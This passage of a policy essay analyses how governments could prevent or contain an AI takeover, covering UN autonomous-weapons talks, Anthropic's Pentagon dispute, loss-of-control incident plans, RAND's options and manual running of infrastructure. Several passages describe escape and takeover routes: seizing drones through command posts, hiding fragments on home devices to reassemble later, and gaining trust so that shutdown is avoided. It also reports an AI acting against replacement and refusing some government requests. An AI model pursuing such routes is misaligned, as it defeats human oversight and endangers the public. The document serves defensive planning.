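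In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to be public. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could lead to a major change in policy.

### Thirteen years of talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

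The treaty's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, so several formal meetings were cancelled. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

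When the talks ended early on 21 November, members had agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

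The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target humans or whose effects people can't predict, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would offer some protection against an AI takeover, since a hostile AI couldn't seize weapons that nobody had built. It would also remove the machines best suited to controlling a population after people had cut the radio links. But remote-controlled drones would remain. So would autonomous weapons that attack vehicles, and new software might redirect some of these weapons against people.

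A treaty that only required human control would give less protection against an AI takeover. When an operator approves an attack on a screen, the drone receives a message, and an AI that had taken over the command post could send the same message. Human approval stops an intruder only if the weapon physically can't fire until someone acts on it directly, such as a soldier connecting the warhead.

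Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, and some observers and former military officers suggest that states prepare to do so, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and no single country can block a majority there. Governments also went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the largest arsenals, which would be the most useful to a hostile AI.

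The talks are a discouraging precedent for an agreement on AGI. After 13 years, governments had still not agreed to negotiate binding rules on weapons that few of them yet use widely. However, a rule that needs the consent of all 128 members is especially hard to pass. An agreement on AI between two governments, such as the chip controls in Plan A, would need only those two to consent, although both would still have to trust their ability to detect cheating.

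### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". According to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

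Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the best current AI models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the armed forces must make operational decisions and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replies that a private company shouldn't constrain military action. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports its lawyers' claims that the restrictions left commanders unsure how they could use Claude and that the restrictions might disable systems during an operation.

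The Pentagon's concern was partly practical. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military still found Claude useful enough to keep using it in the bombing of Iran during the dispute.

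On 4 March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one of them in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had punished the company for its criticism. Her order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

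An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing necessary work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that this law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in work for the department but doesn't cover the rest of the government.

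On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic's restriction would reduce the control delegated to AI, since it would keep one capable, general AI from choosing whom to kill. It wouldn't affect drones that recognise targets with simpler software, and the Pentagon can buy models from other companies. A contract also wouldn't restrain Claude if the model turned out to be hostile. The restriction's value against a takeover would depend on every major supplier adopting it, or on a law that applied to all of them.

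The president's June memorandum takes the opposite approach, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Government approval of changes could protect against a bad update from the maker, much as a regulator's second signature would for robotaxis. But the maker also loses the ability to switch off a model that has begun to misbehave, so the government would need its own way to switch it off and staff who could recognise the problem without the company's help.

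### Rivals and jamming

One of military planners' two main objections to limits is that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine includes a warning that rivals' progress and the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

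Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, on 30 September. He argues that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread precise weapons so widely that the United States now needs quantity as well as quality. A larger fleet would give an AI more drones to seize, so protecting each command post and update server would matter more.

The other objection is that jamming forces armies to use autonomous drones. If jamming stopped 70 per cent of radio-controlled drones and no autonomous ones, an army would need more than three radio-controlled drones to do the work of one autonomous drone. A country that gave up autonomous drones while its enemies kept them could lose a war as a result. Controlling drones through optical fibre avoids jamming, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

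But jamming doesn't always force an army to let the drone choose its target. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones whose operators picked the final targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight if they lost the signal. An earlier version of the American Switchblade 600 could also keep pursuing a target its operator had selected if the connection failed. A treaty could allow a drone to finish an attack that a person had started and still forbid it to look for new targets. That compromise fails where jamming is so strong that the operator never sees the target.

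A treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but the difference between a drone that finishes an attack a person has chosen and one that chooses its own may lie entirely in the software, which an army could change after the inspection. Missile defence is another problem, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide. The American directive already makes exceptions for such defences, and a treaty would almost certainly have to do the same.

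An army can protect its own drones against an AI without a treaty. It can give each unit separate keys, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock the whole arsenal, and store warheads apart from drones in peacetime. If a soldier needs two minutes to fit a warhead, arming 10,000 drones takes about 333 hours of work. Several hundred soldiers could finish in an hour if they believed the order was genuine, but an AI that had broken into the network would have to deceive all of them or find robots that could fit the warheads. Units at the front would still have to keep armed drones ready. Storing the other drones unarmed would slow the army's response to a surprise attack, but rivals would gain little from the delay unless they attacked within the hour it took to fit the warheads.

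## Keeping infrastructure running while an AI is cut off

Limits on robots, cars and drones reduce what a hostile AI could seize, but if one took control of machines anyway, people would have to cut off the computers, networks or power it depends on. An engineer could switch off a single data centre, but if the AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, officials might have to shut down cloud services, parts of the internet or even the power supply. Waterworks, food distributors and hospitals depend on the same networks and grid, so a government might hesitate for days over an order that could kill some of its own citizens, which would give the AI time to spread further.

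### Three classes of incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for such emergencies. It covers only severe cases, in which regaining control of the AI is either extremely costly or impossible, and divides the costly ones into accidental and adversarial incidents.

In an accidental incident, no AI is trying to take power, but many AI systems might, for example, react to one another so quickly that they drain a market or overload a grid before anyone can step in. Gruetzemacher recommends handling these cases with circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can easily reset, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. In an adversarial incident, the AI works against the people trying to stop it. Officials would then escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the AI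 was no longer a threat.

He sorts the responses into three classes by severity:

- **Class 0** measures affect at most a single facility, such as one data centre.
- **Class 1** measures shut down groups of data centres, disrupt networks, or disable and recall robots.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including power and factories.

Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he reserves it for an AI that is about to take power from humanity.

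All these measures target what an AI needs to survive. He lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, roughly from least to most harmful for people to lose. A grid operator would therefore do much better to cut power to data centres while keeping hospitals connected than to black out a whole region. This would still harm people, because many hospitals, pharmacies and food distributors rely on the same data centres for records and orders.

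The shutdown could also last a long time. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles the AI once people reconnect their networks. He accepts that an AI running this way might be very slow. But if officials thought an AI could have hidden itself like this, they would have to clean or replace many computers before switching everything back on, and waterworks would have to manage without outside networks for weeks.

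### RAND's three global options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield computers | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | May not be viable |
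| Shutting down the global internet | Would slow the AI's copying and coordination but not remove it | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industrial control | A temporary disruption may be feasible, but a complete physical shutdown is not |
| Releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power | Unknown | Less than the other two, but people might lose control of these tools as well | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

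The pulse could easily do more harm to people than to the AI. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Power lines are exposed, so the United States might wreck the grid that its hospitals need and leave the AI's computers intact. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

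The internet is hard to shut down because its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. A capable AI might find routes around whatever people disabled. Even if the shutdown worked, people would still have to remove the AI from infected computers and organise that work without the internet.

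Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and thinks these would probably be better wherever officials can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to last resorts, not to a quick response while the AI is still in a few places. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, suggests using the hunter AI later, to remove an AI that people have already contained.

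### What a cheaper shutdown would change

Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare in two ways. The first is to make sure that people can always shut down the machines an AI might use. For example, robots would need regular cryptographic permission from people to keep working, enforced by their hardware. Large power stations and grids would also have a physical shutdown control that no hacker could bypass, and two people would have to identify themselves in person before a restart.

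Expiring permission solves one problem with the shutdown signals that RAND proposed for humanoids, because jamming the radio can't keep a robot running after its permission expires. But if permission lasted 24 hours and came over the internet, a network shutdown would stop every robot in the country within a day, including those carrying medicine around hospitals. Hospitals would need equipment to renew permission on site, and they would have to protect that equipment from the AI too.

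The second kind of preparation makes a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines, backup power and, in places with cold winters, natural gas. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their findings. He calls these measures politically easier than slowing AI development, which is plausible because they would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. He doesn't estimate what they would cost.

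These preparations matter because of how officials would decide. Gruetzemacher proposes that a government order a shutdown only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the shutdown itself would do. Officials would rarely be certain that the threat was real, however. Let H be the harm that a shutdown would prevent, C the harm it would cause, and q the probability that the alarm is genuine. If the shutdown would work, it is worth ordering when

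q > C ÷ H

If the AI could do $1 trillion of damage and a shutdown would cost $200 billion, officials should wait until they are 20 per cent sure the threat is real. If better preparation cut the cost to $50 billion, they could act at 5 per cent. Evidence early in an incident is likely to be weak, so a lower threshold could allow a Class 1 response while the AI is still in a few data centres.

However, officials who acted when they were only 5 per cent confident that an AI had escaped would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and each false alarm would cost $50 billion. Voters would probably not accept a second one. Preparation therefore can't replace good ways of checking whether an AI has escaped.

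### Would resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would be less sure of succeeding. Unlike a threat to retaliate, resilience makes the attempt itself more likely to fail.

To see when that would be enough, give a successful takeover a value of 1 to the AI and a failed one a value of 0. Let W be the value, on the same scale, of what the AI expects if it makes no attempt. An AI that weighs its chances this way will try when its probability of success is greater than W. If c is the chance that officials order a shutdown and e is the chance that the shutdown works, the probability of success is

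p = 1 − c × e

Suppose a shutdown would work 80 per cent of the time. If unprepared officials would order a shutdown in only a quarter of cases, the AI's chance of success is 0.8. If preparation made them willing to order one in three quarters of cases, the AI's chance would fall to 0.4. An AI with a W of 0.6 would have attacked before the preparation but would now hold back, while an AI with a W of 0.2 would attack either way.

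These preparations can deter an AI only if it knows about them, but publishing them in detail would show it what to sabotage first. The AI also has to believe that officials would order it cut off, and to judge its own abilities correctly, since an overconfident AI would attack however good the defences were.

The AI's values are a bigger problem. Gruetzemacher himself warns that an AI may take large risks if it knows that its developers will soon replace it. Such an AI expects to lose everything by waiting, so its W is close to zero and even a small chance of success is worth taking. This may be common, because AI companies often replace their models. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, argues that a hostile AI might not be able to rely on its successor, because it would first have to work out in secret how to make the successor share its goals. If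 that looked too risky, escaping might be the rational choice.

Resilience could even lower W. A country that can manage without its AI systems can switch one off on mere suspicion, which gives a hostile AI less reason to wait. An AI with a high W might not give up, though. It could spend years becoming more useful and more trusted, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, until nobody wanted to order a shutdown. Deterrence would still have delayed the AI, but the delay would have helped only people who were looking for the problem.

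Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to spend money on resilience, though it may be a bonus. The stronger reason is that a less disruptive shutdown helps even against an AI that nothing would deter, and also in accidental incidents, where, as Gruetzemacher notes, there is nobody to deter.

### How long plants can run by hand

A plant that disconnects from outside networks can often keep running on its own control network, which may be enough if the AI is outside the plant. If the AI may have got into the control system, or if the operator had put the AI in charge of the plant, staff need to run the plant manually. This is harder because they also have to work without the central control system, reading gauges and setting valves themselves.

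In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), only 15 per cent of 696 practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent didn't know. Security chiefs, in a smaller sample, were far more confident. Everyone who answered expected the plant to survive the complete loss of its office systems, 38 per cent of them indefinitely on isolated equipment and 62 per cent temporarily by hand. Yet only 14 per cent reported routine technical tests.

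The 15 per cent is not an estimate of how many towns would keep their water, because the survey measured opinions and covered many industries. Some factories can stop for a week, so they have little reason to prepare, but a waterworks can't. The 40 per cent who don't know are more worrying, because most of them could find out with a weekend of practice. In 2023, 56 per cent of respondents to the SANS Institute's survey said they had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual way. That was a different question, and a plan that works for a day may not work for three.

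The ability to run a plant by hand depends largely on a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that a third of organisations are using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. If those tools run in the cloud, the plant would lose them just when it needed more staff.

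Some plants would also lose software that helps run the equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that, in a separate SANS survey, 26 per cent of the AI systems in regular industrial use could send data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26 per cent could. Operators could disconnect the AI for an afternoon, before any emergency, to see what stops.

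The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and on Plymouth, Minnesota, in 2026 showed that utilities can run equipment by hand. These attacks are weaker evidence of how utilities would cope with a national shutdown, when suppliers, contractors and neighbouring towns would all have problems at the same time.

Governments have begun to ask for much more than 48 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. Isolation means disconnecting completely from other systems and the internet, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. In July 2026 CISA (2026) and the Australian agency published joint advice on how to do this. CISA asks operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation and to rehearse manual operation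 in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The agencies were thinking of cyberattacks and conflict, but the same preparation would help if a government shut down networks to stop an AI.

Hidden dependence on office computers is a common obstacle to running a plant in isolation. A plant with its own network may still use an office server to check passwords or set its clocks, and then fail hours after losing that connection. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water industry's information-sharing group WaterISAC, therefore tells utilities to map every connection, remove such dependencies, test isolation regularly and keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

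The advice is not binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Some utilities will struggle to follow it. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that some old systems can't be isolated without creating serious operational problems. Plants with such systems may do better to spend the money on practising manual operation.

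### A waterworks disconnected for a week

Suppose a government shuts down outside networks for seven days, and a waterworks decides to run by hand because it doesn't trust its control system. The plant supplies 20,000 people with 8 million litres a day, and its tower holds 48 hours of water when full. All figures in this example are assumptions.

| What the plant needs | Assumed use | Assumed stock | How long it lasts |
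|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 twelve-hour shifts a day | 6 operators, each able to work 5 shifts in a week | 5 days |
| Coagulant, which clumps dirt together so that filters catch it | 240 kg a day | 2,400 kg | 10 days |
| Chlorine | 16 kg a day | 240 kg | 15 days |
| Diesel, needed only if the grid fails | 1,440 litres a day | 3,000 litres | 2 days |
| Spare parts | A 30 per cent chance of at least one breakdown in the week | One of each common part | Probably the week |
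| Test kits for local readings | 12 chlorine tests a day | 100 tests | 8 days |

If the grid stays on, the plant runs out of staff first. Normally one operator can monitor everything from a screen, but running the plant by hand takes three people at a time to adjust the chemicals, switch the pumps and drive between pumping stations. After five days, each of the six operators has worked 60 hours. Covering the week takes 42 shifts and they can work 30, so three more trained people would be enough. These could be retired operators or staff from a nearby town, but they would need to have practised at this plant.

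Local readings are slower than electronic ones, and the delay matters more for chlorine dosing than for the water level in the tower. If the pumps stopped just after someone had checked the tower, it would lose only about 4 per cent of its water in the two hours before the next visit. If the chlorine dose were wrong, badly treated water could leave the plant between tests.

If the power fails too, the generator's diesel runs out first, after about 50 hours. A full tower supplies the town for another 48 hours, so the taps run dry early on the fifth day. If people halved their water use from the start, and this halved the generator's fuel use, the diesel and the tower together would last about eight days. The generator wouldn't save quite that much fuel in practice, but asking people to use less water is still the cheapest measure available. The town would have to reach them without the internet,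 perhaps by local radio or loudspeaker van.

Spare parts are the hardest to predict. The 30 per cent figure assumes ten critical devices that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of failing on any day:

1 − 0.995⁷⁰ ≈ 0.30

Most weeks would pass without a breakdown, but a failed part with no replacement could stop the plant on the first morning.

Over Australia's three months, chemicals would also become a serious problem. The plant would use about 21.6 tonnes of coagulant in 90 days, nine times its stock. It could build larger tanks, but chlorine solution weakens in storage. Otherwise it would depend on deliveries from a supplier whose ordering and payment systems might also be down. A written agreement to deliver first and bill later would cost little. Officials would also have to decide which towns got the diesel and lorries first.

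### Who could give the order

In the United States, CISA coordinates the civilian response to a major cyberattack, but it has no clear power to direct other agencies during a crisis, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. The agencies would coordinate through a group that CSIS describes as informal. Private companies own most infrastructure, and they must cooperate with the government only under certain regulations, contracts and emergency powers.

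Some of those emergency powers are broad, but Congress wrote them for other crises. The Communications Act lets the president close telephone and cable facilities during a war or the threat of one, and it is unclear whether an escaped AI would count. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary give emergency orders to power companies once the president declares a grid security emergency. Those orders are meant to protect or restore the electricity supply, so using them to cut off data centres might be open to challenge.

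Officials who rehearsed such a crisis weren't sure what they could do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how current and former officials and analysts handled RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems and keep the rest running, but they didn't know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down, or what the side effects would be. Many of the machines might also be foreign-made, in which case the US government would need help from companies abroad.

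The players in RAND's exercise said the United States had no plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down. The exercise is evidence of how unprepared officials felt in 2025, but not that an AI could spread rapidly, because RAND wrote that into the scenario.

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), deals with the period before an AI has spread. Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and AI companies agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources, consider making companies report dangerous incidents, and protect employees who speak out. They want AI companies to decide in advance who gets told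 about a problem, rehearse this regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Even if governments adopted all of this, it seems nobody would be clearly responsible for several decisions. One is whether to declare that an AI is out of control, on evidence that may come mostly from the company that built it. Another is which data centres lose power and which hospitals and waterworks keep it. A third is when it is safe to reconnect, while businesses lose money every day and the AI may be hiding. If the AI is also running abroad, other governments must agree to act, or the United States would have to violate their sovereignty.

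CSIS proposes giving one agency, such as CISA, more authority and bringing the agencies together in a physical operations centre. A physical centre matters because officials who shut down the networks would also lose their own email and video calls.
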